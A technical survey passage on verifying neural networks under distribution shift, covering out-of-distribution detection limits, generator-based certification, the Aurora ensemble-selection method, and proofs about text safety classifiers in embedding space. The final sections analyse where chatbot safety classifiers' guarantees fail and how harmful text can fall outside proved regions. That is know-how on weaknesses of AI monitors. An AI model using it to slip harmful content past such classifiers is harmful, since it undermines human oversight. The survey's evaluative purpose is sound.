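The 2021 method keeps the accuracy of the large classifier, but its guarantees are weak. It guarantees an AUC of only 53.3%, and random guessing would give 50%. A better proof could raise the guarantee to at most 54.1%, because Meinke and colleagues reduced the AUC to that level when they searched for the most damaging changes to the house numbers. An engineer using the system also has to pick a confidence threshold below which it rejects an image. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, neither this method nor its competitors could guarantee a useful rate of rejection.

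These measurements are out of date because they come from networks much smaller than current ones, but the mathematics has not changed. Each proof covers a ball of inputs around an existing image. The researchers used a few datasets to measure how well the guarantees carry over to new kinds of image, but did not prove that they do.

### When detection is possible

All these methods train on examples of unfamiliar images or noise. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what an algorithm can achieve if it trains only on familiar examples. It must then tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones in a mixture of both. They call detection learnable for a collection of possible distributions if, whichever is the true one, the error approaches the lowest achievable value as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for the whole collection.

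Detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable without restrictions on the distributions. One reason is that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap. Suppose both sources are equally likely to produce a particular blurred photograph. It is better to accept the photograph if 10% of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, and to reject it if 90% are. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so this percentage can't be estimated from them.

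Detection may not be learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered rules of the form "every number from 0 to 1 is familiar except one". No finite sample of familiar numbers is enough to identify the missing one, and all the unfamiliar inputs may be that number. They used this example to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the set of candidate rules is simple enough and contains a perfect one. They also proved that, if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of distributions without overlap, which is 25% when half the inputs are unfamiliar.

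*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to the AUC. It also proves that, for fully connected networks, detection without overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so meeting it is no help in practice.

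Stronger assumptions make detection possible. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish between an error that eventually becomes small and a training set whose required size somebody can state in advance:

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Does the error eventually become small? | Can one state the required number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
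| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within a known limit | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in general, with two or more input values | Not in general |
| As in the row above, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | Not in general, even with a known maximum width |

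If a gap of known size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the algorithm accepts any input closer to a training example than the width of the gap. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and as examples accumulate it accepts nearly all the familiar ones. A smooth density of unfamiliar inputs has a similar effect, because it must be zero at a familiar point and cannot rise quickly nearby.

If the familiar region is convex, the natural method is to accept everything between training examples. This fails if nearly all the familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc. The accepted area is then a polygon that touches the edge only at the training examples, so it leaves out almost every new familiar input. Requiring the familiar inputs to have a probability density rules this case out, because a density cannot concentrate them on the edge, which has zero area.

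A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is plausible when a digit classifier receives photographs of cars. Even if the raw pixels show no gap, there may be one in the network's representation space, which contains the vectors into which the network turns its inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that properties like these may explain why detectors do well on standard benchmarks. A gap is much harder to justify for a reward model, because the policy starts with responses that may closely resemble the test data and moves away in small steps, so there may be no gap between familiar and unfamiliar responses.

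### Putting a generator in the specification

Detectors are meant to reject unfamiliar inputs, but some unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph of a stop sign in fog, still have a correct label. Verification usually covers a small ball around a clear photograph, meaning every image whose pixels each differ from it by at most a small amount. The foggy photograph is outside this ball. If fog of brightness 0.8 hides 30% of a black pixel, the pixel's value rises from 0 to 0.24, which is 24 times the change of 0.01 allowed for CIFAR-10. A ball large enough to include this change would also include images with arbitrary patterns drawn over the sign.

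*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* describes a way to state the condition more precisely. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), the researchers train a generator G, a network that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and produces a changed version of the image. In the fog example, z might describe how thick and how even the fog is. They connect the generator to the classifier f and try to prove that

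f(G(x, z)) is the correct label for every z within a distance ε of a typical value

The verifier treats the two networks as a single network that takes z as input. The precondition is again a simple region, but it describes realistic changes that may affect every pixel.

The researchers also developed a new method for bounding such networks. It starts with a rough description of each unit and refines that description where the proof fails. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes the same work, with experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The method certified larger sets of changes than earlier methods did. The annual verification competition then adopted a benchmark of this kind. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes the benchmark, in which a generator slants handwritten digits.

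The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator has never learned to make patchy fog, the result gives no information about patchy fog. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* acknowledges this dependence and recommends that people inspect the generated changes and any counterexamples. A person can judge whether a counterexample is a realistic image, but an UNSAT answer provides no counterexample to inspect, so a missing kind of fog can easily go unnoticed.

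The 2026 competition includes a network that generates road scenes. According to Ladner and colleagues, its inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the generated picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The query has five inputs, like those for ACAS Xu. But a proof shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other, and both could be inaccurate for real camera images.

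More recent work puts the generator in a closed loop, where it replaces the camera and turns the vehicle's state into a picture for the controller. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that covers all the surroundings the generator can produce but only a random sample of starting states. For the other starting states, the method gives a statistical bound that depends on how the researchers drew the sample.

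The numbers that control the surroundings also add variation that may be unrealistic and may prevent a proof. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes these numbers, so that each state produces exactly one picture. This makes the loop easier to verify but leaves out changes in the surroundings, which are a large part of why cameras are hard to verify.

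*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) restores the variation with a generator made only of operations that standard verifiers can bound. It reproduced unseen camera frames more faithfully than earlier generators did, with up to 130 times fewer parameters. On a benchmark with colour images, the method reached a conclusion for over 80% of the possible states. The researchers state that the guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the generator is faithful. They measured its faithfulness on held-out frames, so the proof about the controller still depends on an ordinary test set for the generator.

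For simple scenes, engineers can avoid a learned generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) divides a scene into objects, computes how each pixel can change as the objects move or turn, and combines the results into bounds on the whole picture. The researchers demonstrated it on three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. A few geometric rules describe every picture in these tasks, but nobody has comparable rules for fog on a real road.

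## Aurora: proving that separately trained networks agree on unseen inputs

In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) use a verifier without knowing the right output. Every specification so far has stated what a network should output, such as a right turn, low confidence or the correct label. They instead train several networks for the same task, use the verifier to measure how far the networks can disagree anywhere in a range of unfamiliar inputs, and keep the ones that disagree least. The verifier proves only that the networks agree. Inferring that they are also right assumes that wrong networks are wrong in different ways.

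The main example is Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Sending too fast causes congestion and lost data, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. The network receives three statistics from each of the last ten time steps: whether delays are growing, how the current delay compares with the shortest so far, and how many packets the computer sent for each one the receiver acknowledged. Its only output is a change in the sending rate. Aurora trains only on synthetic traffic over one simulated link, so it will meet unfamiliar conditions in use, and the best response to them is hard to determine.

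### The largest gap between two networks

The networks have the same design and training procedure and differ only in random choices, such as their starting weights. For two networks N1 and N2 and a stated range of inputs, the pairwise disagreement threshold is the smallest number α for which

|N1(x) − N2(x)| ≤ α for every input x in the range

In other words, α is the largest gap between their outputs. The researchers find it as follows:

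1. Join the two networks into one that feeds the same input to both halves and returns both outputs.
2. Ask a verifier whether any input in the range makes the outputs differ by at least a (SAT if so, UNSAT if not).
3. Start with a halfway between 0 and an upper limit that an engineer has chosen. After SAT, search the upper half of the interval, and after UNSAT, search the lower half.
4. Stop when the interval is narrow enough. For Aurora, the researchers used a precision of 1.

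For example, suppose three networks learn to output their single input x from training data between 0 and 2. All three are perfect in that range but differ above it. Network A outputs x, network B outputs x + ReLU(x − 2)/4, and network C outputs x − ReLU(x − 2), which stays at 2 when x is above 2. If the new range runs from 0 to 10, each pair differs most at x = 10, where A gives 10, B gives 12 and C gives 2. The thresholds are 2 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and 10 for B and C.

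With an upper limit of 12, the search for A and B tries a = 6 (UNSAT), 3 (UNSAT), 1.5 (SAT) and 2.25 (UNSAT), which places the threshold between 1.5 and 2.25.

### Dropping the networks that disagree

A network's disagreement score is the average of its thresholds with all the other networks. In the example, A scores (2 + 8)/2 = 5, B scores (2 + 10)/2 = 6 and C scores (8 + 10)/2 = 9. After the procedure drops C and recalculates the scores, A and B score 2 each. In most experiments, each round removed the quarter of the networks with the highest scores. The procedure stops when the remaining scores are nearly equal or after a set number of rounds.

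Scores can be nearly equal and still be high. When only two networks remain, their scores are always equal, because both measure the gap between those two networks. If only B and C were left, both would score 10 and the procedure would keep both. An engineer therefore also has to check the remaining thresholds.

### Results on four tasks

Amir and colleagues tested the procedure on Aurora and three simpler tasks. In Cartpole, a network moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In Mountain Car, it drives a car out of a valley to a flag. The arithmetic networks receive ten numbers and must add the first two, ignoring the rest.

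All the networks did well on familiar inputs. The researchers then ran them on unfamiliar inputs to see which failed, and compared the results with the procedure's choices. The last column of the table gives the probability that three networks picked at random from the same pool would all be good.

| Task | Training conditions | New conditions | Networks | Failed on new inputs | Kept by the procedure | Chance that three random picks are all good |
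|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Cart within 2.4 of the centre | 2.4 to 10 from the centre | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2% |
| Mountain Car | Position −1.2 to 0.6 | Position −2.4 to 0.9, with a farther flag | 16 | 4 | 3 or 5 | 39% for three |
| Aurora, short training | Starts at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity | Starts at 2 to 8 times the capacity | 16 | 9 | 3 | 6% |
| Aurora, long training | As above | As above | 16 | 5 | 3 | 29% |
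| Arithmetic | Numbers from −10 to 10 | Numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8% |

Every network the procedure kept was good. (For Mountain Car, the paper's main text lists five networks kept and its appendix lists three.) The procedure also dropped many good networks, including four of the seven in the first Aurora experiment, which is acceptable if an engineer needs only one good network.

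The Cartpole result is the most impressive, because picking networks at random would rarely do as well. The arithmetic test was easier than it looks, because the researchers trained 50 networks and used only the five best and five worst. The Mountain Car result is weak evidence because most networks in the pool were already good.

Amir and colleagues recognised the problem with Mountain Car and repeated the experiment with the same four bad networks and fewer good ones. They first tried all 495 ways of adding four good networks to the four bad ones. At least one bad network survived in 372 of these pools, although the chance that a random survivor was good rose from 50% to 74%. With two good networks and four bad ones, that chance rose from 33% to 54%. A different rule, which cuts the list at the largest jump between scores, raised it to 87% with four good networks and 63% with two.

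Bad networks were also in the majority on Cartpole and in the first Aurora experiment, yet none survived, so a bad majority alone does not make the procedure fail. The outcome probably also depends on how closely the bad networks resemble one another.

### Proof compared with faster searches

A verifier is slow, so Amir and colleagues also tried estimating the thresholds by gradient search. This search can miss the largest disagreement between two networks and so make them seem to agree more closely than they do. For the Aurora networks with short training, it found the same threshold as the verifier for 104 of the 120 pairs and a lower one for the other 16. With these estimates, a bad network remained under one of three removal rules. On Cartpole, the search matched the verifier for only 56 pairs, and bad networks remained under all three rules.

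With 1,000 randomly sampled inputs, the main removal rule left the same three networks as with the verifier, both on Cartpole and on Aurora with long training. But bad networks remained in some of the runs on Mountain Car and on Aurora with short training.

The researchers also tested a common measure of uncertainty, the spread of outputs within a group of networks. They measured this spread on 10,000 random inputs for all 560 possible groups of three Cartpole networks. The group with the smallest spread included a bad network.

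Gradient search does worse than the verifier on Cartpole and Mountain Car partly because it handles the unusual measure of disagreement used there badly. The researchers compared two networks only on inputs where both push in the same direction. They found the largest gap when both push right and the largest when both push left, and used the smaller of the two. A low threshold on these tasks therefore doesn't rule out an input on which one network pushes left and the other right. For Aurora and the arithmetic networks, they used the plain difference, so the threshold limits the gap on every input in the range.

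### From agreement to correctness

If each input has a single right answer, two conclusions about correctness follow from a proved threshold.

If two networks differ by α on some input, at least one of them is wrong by at least α/2 there. Among the arithmetic networks that the procedure dropped, pairs of bad networks had an average threshold of 299, so in a typical pair one network must be wrong by at least about 150 somewhere in the range. If one network is never wrong by more than e, a second network that stays within α of it is never wrong by more than e + α.

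Without that outside knowledge, agreement puts no limit on the error. In the three-network example, the training data between 0 and 2 also fit the rule "output x, but never more than 2". If that were the right rule, C would be the only correct network, and at x = 10 A would be wrong by 8 and B by 10. The gaps and scores would be the same, so the procedure would still drop C.

Inferring correctness from agreement therefore assumes that successful networks behave alike while unsuccessful ones fail in different ways, a premise Amir and colleagues adapt from the opening of *Anna Karenina*. Their results give it some support. In all five experiments, the average threshold among the dropped networks was 21% to 63% lower for pairs of good networks than for pairs of bad ones.

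Work on classifiers also supports the premise in part. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a finding that when two networks are trained on the same data with different random choices, the share of ordinary test inputs they agree on is about the same as the share they classify correctly. Their agreement on new distributions is strongly correlated with their agreement on the old one, which lets researchers predict accuracy without labels. But the survey also describes an experiment in which changing the balance of rare and common features in the data broke the link between agreement and accuracy.

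### How networks come to share an error

Networks with the same design tend to extrapolate in the same way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a ReLU network's output becomes almost perfectly linear along any direction from the origin soon after the input leaves the training range. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and confirmed it in experiments with other sizes. Such networks therefore cannot keep following a curve beyond their training data. For example, if several networks learn x² from data between −1 and 1 and each continues with the slope it had at the edge, they will all give about 5 at x = 3 instead of the correct 9.

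This tendency helps with addition. Xu and colleagues also proved that very wide ReLU networks learn a linear rule correctly everywhere if they have enough training data in every direction from the origin. Data between −10 and 10 for all ten numbers meet that condition. The arithmetic experiment was therefore a favourable test of the premise, and multiplication would have been a harder one. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) likewise attributes success on linear tasks to the match between the task and the linear pieces that make up a ReLU network.

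Networks can also agree because they stop responding to the input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs drifted towards the answer that would have scored best in training if the network had to give the same answer to every input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is a 10% probability for each class. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the layers' constant terms determined the output. Separately trained networks that drift this way will agree closely, whatever the right answer is.

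Hein and colleagues proved that confidence rises as inputs are scaled up without limit, while Kang and colleagues used noisy, rotated or differently drawn images. They also found exceptions, including inputs that an attacker had designed to cause errors.

Direct measurements show that shared errors are common. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) reports that image classifiers that learn similar features make similar mistakes far more often than chance would produce. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) used a verifier to look for shared failures. They took images of digits and clothes that all their networks classified correctly, and searched for a small change to each image that would make two networks both get it wrong. The search succeeded in 49,978 of 108,000 cases, including any in which the two networks chose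 different wrong labels.

Language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

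Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect for language models that judge which of two responses is better, a task close to that of a reward model. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The comparison closest to Aurora involves two judges that differed only in the random choices of their training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. Varying only the random choices, as Amir and colleagues did, may therefore be a poor way to expose shared errors.

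### Limits of the method

Amir and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee that the selected networks are correct. The method also assumes that a task has one good solution. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, two good networks may disagree completely.

The engineer must also know the range of every input. For Aurora, turning "heavy congestion" into limits on 30 numbers took expertise in networking. Amir and colleagues point out that setting such limits is harder when another network produces the inputs. Language reward models have this problem because they turn words into learned vectors before processing them.

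Network size is a further obstacle. An Aurora network has 48 ReLU units and about 1,500 parameters, while the smallest reward model that Wu and colleagues tested has about two million times as many parameters. Comparing 16 networks means examining 120 pairs, with several queries for each. All but 12 of the 24,000 queries in the Aurora experiments finished within the 12-hour limit. The experiments used the verifier Marabou, in which Zhou and colleagues later found bugs using planted counterexamples. Verifiers that always reach an answer also require piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, but transformers use smooth ones.

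Newer tools bound the difference between two networks layer by layer, instead of bounding each network separately. According to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), this gives tighter bounds when the networks have the same design and similar weights. Networks trained from different random starting weights usually end up with different final weights, so they may benefit much less.

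Related tools compare two runs of a single network to prove that similar inputs always give similar outputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows that reusing the two-network method unchanged for this purpose gives imprecise or even unsound results. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved more such problems than earlier tools. However, they tested only ACAS Xu and small image networks, and their method sometimes cannot decide whether the property holds.

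Reward models would also need a different measure of disagreement. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, so two reward models can rank every response identically and still give all of them very different scores. A useful query would have to compare the two models on the score difference between two responses, which means running each model twice and searching over pairs of responses.

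## Text safety classifiers: proofs about regions of internal representations

A text safety classifier reads a message to or from a chatbot and decides whether to flag it as harmful. It is usually built like a language reward model, with a transformer that converts the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and a final layer that converts the vector into a score. Researchers have drawn regions around the vectors of known messages and tried to prove that the classifier gives every point in a region the right label. They use vectors because they cannot put limits on the words of a message as they can on the distances and angles for ACAS Xu. These proofs can be exact and need very little computing. However, a point in a region may not correspond to any text, and the vector of a harmful text may fall outside every region.

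### Why a small ball has no clear meaning for text

The images in a small ball around a photograph look almost the same as the original, but a small edit to a sentence can reverse its meaning. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by only one letter. Differently worded sentences can also mean the same thing. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" ask the same question but share only one word. A ball of sentences within a few edits of the original would therefore often include sentences with different meanings and leave out paraphrases.

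*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that moves verification into representation space. An embedding model, a transformer trained to map sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors, converts each sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies that vector. The verifier checks only the small network, whose inputs are numbers that can change gradually.

This creates a new problem, which *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls the embedding gap. Most vectors in a region don't correspond to any sentence, so a proof about infinitely many points may cover hardly any text beyond the sentence in the middle. Sentences with different meanings can also fall in the same region. For example, the researchers asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase a message whose writer likes chatting to humans and asks "are you one?". One answer was "Do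 you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences lie in a region where the network provably gives every point the same label, it must label one of them wrongly.

### Proving more regions or covering more sentences

Casadio and colleagues studied two kinds of message that a chatbot should recognise reliably. One dataset contains 3,400 ways of asking whether the chatbot is a machine and 3,400 other sentences. Some laws require chatbots to answer this question truthfully. The other dataset contains medical and non-medical questions. The embedding model had 22 million parameters. The classifier took 30 numbers per sentence as input and had one hidden layer of 128 units. In 2024, the annual verification competition adopted a benchmark made by this method, and Ladner and colleagues still include it in 2026.

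The researchers measured two percentages for each way of drawing regions. Verifiability is the share of regions in which a verifier proves that every point gets the right label. Generalisability is the share of new sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region. They made the new sentences by randomly changing letters and words in the original ones, and for the medical questions they also used a language model to rewrite the originals.

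The table gives results for an ordinary classifier and ERAN, a verifier that relies on bounds. Here, a ball of radius 0.005 means that each of the 30 numbers can change by up to 0.005.

| Regions | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls of radius 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
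| Balls of radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| A box around reworded versions of each sentence | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box around all the sentences, trimmed to exclude the other class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

The smallest balls give the best proofs, but those proofs are the least useful because they cover so few sentences. In the medical dataset, these balls contained 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. Making a ball ten times as wide in 30 dimensions multiplies its volume by 10^30, so it contains many more sentences but also many more points where the classifier may fail.

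Boxes built from rewordings do better because their shape follows the ways a sentence can vary. To build one, the researchers reword a sentence several times and convert all the versions into vectors. They then rotate the axes to match the directions in which the vectors vary most, so that the box fits more tightly, and use the lowest and highest value on each axis as the box's bounds. For the robot questions, these boxes had almost the same average volume as the balls of radius 0.05, but they contained more new sentences and were easier to verify. Together they filled about 6 × 10^−23 of the volume of a box around the whole training set and contained nearly half of the new sentences.

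Marabou, a stronger verifier that is also complete, raised the share of these boxes verified from 1.8% to 11.7% for the robot questions and from 50.1% to 61.6% for the medical ones. The researchers also searched each box for the point where the classifier did worst and trained it to classify that point correctly. This raised the shares Marabou verified to 45.1% and 82.2%, while accuracy on ordinary test sentences fell by about one percentage point. Adding the rewritten medical questions to the training data instead reduced the share verified to 38.2%.

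These generalisability figures count sentences in all the regions, including those the verifier could not prove. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the proved regions. For the best classifier, the verifier proved 73.5% of the medical boxes, and those proved boxes contained 70.6% of the reworded questions. For the robot questions, the figures were 21.9% and 21.7%. The medical test used 15,530 rewordings, the same number the researchers had generated to build the boxes, so the two sets are probably the same, which would also explain why the two percentages are so close. Even the fresh rewordings in the first experiment came from questions already in the dataset, so neither experiment measured how often an unrelated medical question would fall inside a proved region.

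Larger embedding models made verification harder. With vectors from a 2.7-billion-parameter model, Marabou verified only 24.9% of the medical boxes. The boxes were also far larger by volume than those from the small model.

### Sentences in the wrong region

A proof about a box of rewordings is based on the assumption that they keep the meaning of the original. Casadio and colleagues had two annotators check a sample of the rewordings. For robot questions rephrased by Vicuna, one annotator judged that the label no longer applied in 20% of cases and the other in 24%. The annotators often disagreed about which cases these were, so people cannot always settle which sentences belong in a region.

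To measure how often the proved regions contained sentences from the opposite class, the researchers reworded sentences from that class and checked whether their vectors fell inside. At worst, 3 of the 3,400 regions for robot questions contained such a sentence. One was "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?". None of the medical regions contained any. These results are encouraging, but the check covers only the sentences the researchers generated.

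An intruder in a region meant to catch medical questions causes an unnecessary refusal, but a dangerous message in a region meant to identify safe messages comes with a proof that the classifier will call it safe. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend proving regions only for the class that the system must catch. They propose placing a small verified classifier in front of a large language model and sending the messages it catches to a system with fixed answers. The classifier and the proved regions can be used together, because checking whether a new message's vector lies inside a box takes only a few comparisons.

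*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) avoids the embedding gap by testing real text. It defines a robust safety classifier as one that gives a response and all its paraphrases the same label, and measures this on paraphrases that a language model has confirmed to have the same meaning. Every failure found this way is a text that a person can read, but the result covers only the paraphrases tested.

### An exact formula for the final layer

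The classifiers in those experiments were tiny. Large safety classifiers are themselves transformers, and the bounds that general verifiers compute become too loose over so many layers. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid this by verifying only the last step, in which the classifier converts the transformer's final vector x into a score:

f(x) = σ(w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + b)

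The weights w and the bias b are fixed after training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which also appears in the Bradley–Terry model. The classifier flags a text if its score exceeds a threshold τ. The goal is to prove that every point in a box, where each x_i lies between l_i and u_i, scores above τ.

The sigmoid always rises, so the point with the lowest weighted sum also has the lowest score. Each coordinate of a box can vary without affecting the others, so the sum is lowest when each term w_i x_i is as low as possible. If w_i is positive, that happens at l_i, and if w_i is negative, it happens at u_i. The lowest possible sum is therefore

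z_min = min(w_1 l_1, w_1 u_1) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b

If σ(z_min) is above τ, the answer is UNSAT, and the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise the answer is SAT, and the corner that gives z_min is a counterexample. The calculation needs one pass over the coordinates and no search.

For example, suppose a classifier takes vectors with two coordinates and has weights (2, −1), bias −1 and a threshold of 0.5. Two harmful examples have the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 1.5). Their weighted sums, including the bias, are 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 1.5 − 1 = 1.5, which give scores of 0.73 and 0.82, so the classifier flags both. The smallest box around them runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1.5 in the second. The first weight is positive and the second negative, so the score is lowest at the corner (1, 1.5). The sum there is 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the score is 0.38,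 so the answer is SAT even though the classifier flags both examples.

The box includes the failing corner only because of its shape. Every point on the straight line between the two examples has a sum between 1 and 1.5 and passes. Similarly, if any number of examples all pass, so does every weighted average of them, and no verifier is needed to prove this. A box also contains points that are not averages of the examples, and these can fail. Kezins and colleagues reduce this extra space by rotating the box to fit the data, as Casadio and colleagues did. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged. In the example, a box aligned with the two points would shrink to the line between them, and the verifier would return UNSAT.

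### Three toxicity classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew their regions around the vectors of 10,000 harmful examples from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements about groups of people. For each classifier, they tried one box around all the examples and then several smaller boxes around clusters of similar ones.

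The answer was SAT for all three classifiers, with one box or several. The results do not give a separate answer for each box, so with several boxes, SAT means that at least one contained a violating point.

For the single boxes, the classifiers' scores on the 10,000 harmful examples already determined the answer. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds, and a box that contains a failing example must contain a violating point. Running each classifier on the examples would have led to the same conclusion and also shown which texts it missed. Kezins and colleagues argue that these failures show that the SAT answers are not merely a result of boxes that are too large. This is right for the single boxes, but the clustering method can leave unusual examples out of every cluster, so the failing examples may not explain the SAT answers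 for the smaller boxes.

They also tested how well the boxes describe harmful text in general by building them from 9,900 of the examples and checking whether the vectors of the other 100 fell inside. The single box contained 83% of these held-out examples for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Using several boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28% and lowered GPT-2's to about 61%. The single GPT-2 box also contained many harmless examples, so an UNSAT answer for that box would have proved that the classifier wrongly flags them.

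Kezins and colleagues conclude from the low figure that Llama spreads its representations of harm over a wide and scattered region. The number of coordinates may explain much of it. If all the examples come from the same distribution, the chance that a new one is higher or lower than all 9,900 earlier ones in a given coordinate is 2/9,901, or about 0.02%. To be inside the box, it must stay within the earlier range in every coordinate. If the coordinates are independent, the probability of this is

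(1 − 2/9,901)^d

The standard small version of GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, so the estimated share of new examples inside the box is 86%, close to the measured 83%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, the estimate is 44%. Rotating the box to fit the 9,900 examples closely probably excludes even more new ones. A box in thousands of dimensions can therefore miss most new examples even if nothing about them is unusual.

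### Certified coverage

Since every box configuration failed, Kezins and colleagues also asked a weaker question: what share of harmful vectors would pass? They modeled the harmful vectors with a mixture of multidimensional bell curves. If vectors follow a bell curve, so do weighted sums of their entries, so it is easy to calculate the probability that the sum exceeds the value corresponding to the threshold.

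With the weights from the earlier example, suppose that harmful vectors have an average of (1.5, 0.75) and that each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum then has an average of 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 and a variance of 2² × 0.25 + 1² × 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.12. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of 0, which is 1.12 standard deviations below the average. The certified coverage is the share of the bell curve above 0, which is about 87%.

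The table gives results at two thresholds. The first balances missed harmful texts against false alarms. The second is low enough to catch all 100 harmful examples in the researchers' evaluation set. The false-alarm counts follow from the paper's reported accuracy and precision.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Certified coverage | 55% | 90% | 80% |
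| Harmless examples flagged, out of 100 | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| Low threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Certified coverage | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Harmless examples flagged, out of 100 | 59 | 83 | 3 |

BERT's coverage of 100% comes at the price of flagging more than half of the harmless examples.

Certified coverage is a share of the fitted bell curves, and it may differ from the share of real harmful texts that the classifier catches. For BERT, the researchers used a single bell curve, so the certificate depends only on the average and spread of the examples' weighted sums. Certified coverage was 55% at the balanced threshold, but BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful examples in the evaluation set at that threshold. The gap is too large to be chance, so either the curve fits badly or the 100 examples differ from the 10,000. Counting how many of the 10,000 examples score above the threshold would help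 decide between these explanations without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

Llama's certificate has a further weakness. Its vectors have so many coordinates that 10,000 examples are too few to estimate reliably how the coordinates vary together, so the researchers treated those within each bell curve as unrelated. They acknowledge that this may understate how widely harmful vectors spread. Llama correctly flagged all 100 harmful examples, but the researchers had chosen its threshold using the same examples, so this was not an independent test.

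### The missing link between text and region

A guarantee about harmful text would need proofs of two statements:

1. The transformer places the vector of every harmful text inside the region.
2. The final layer gives every point in the region a score above the threshold.

The formula settles only the second. The first concerns the whole transformer and depends on a definition of harmful text, the specification that people could not write down. The held-out examples provide some evidence about the first. For Llama, 77 of the 100 fell outside the single box, so even an UNSAT answer would not have covered them. Kezins and colleagues also point out that their regions give no guarantee about kinds of harm missing from the examples, such as encouragement of self-harm.

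A SAT answer has the opposite problem, because the violating point may not be the vector of any text. A language model accepts texts of limited length made from a fixed vocabulary, so only finitely many texts are possible, while a box contains infinitely many points. Nearly all of the box's volume therefore corresponds to nothing that a person could type. A violating point can still be a concern, because the vector of a real text may lie very close to it.

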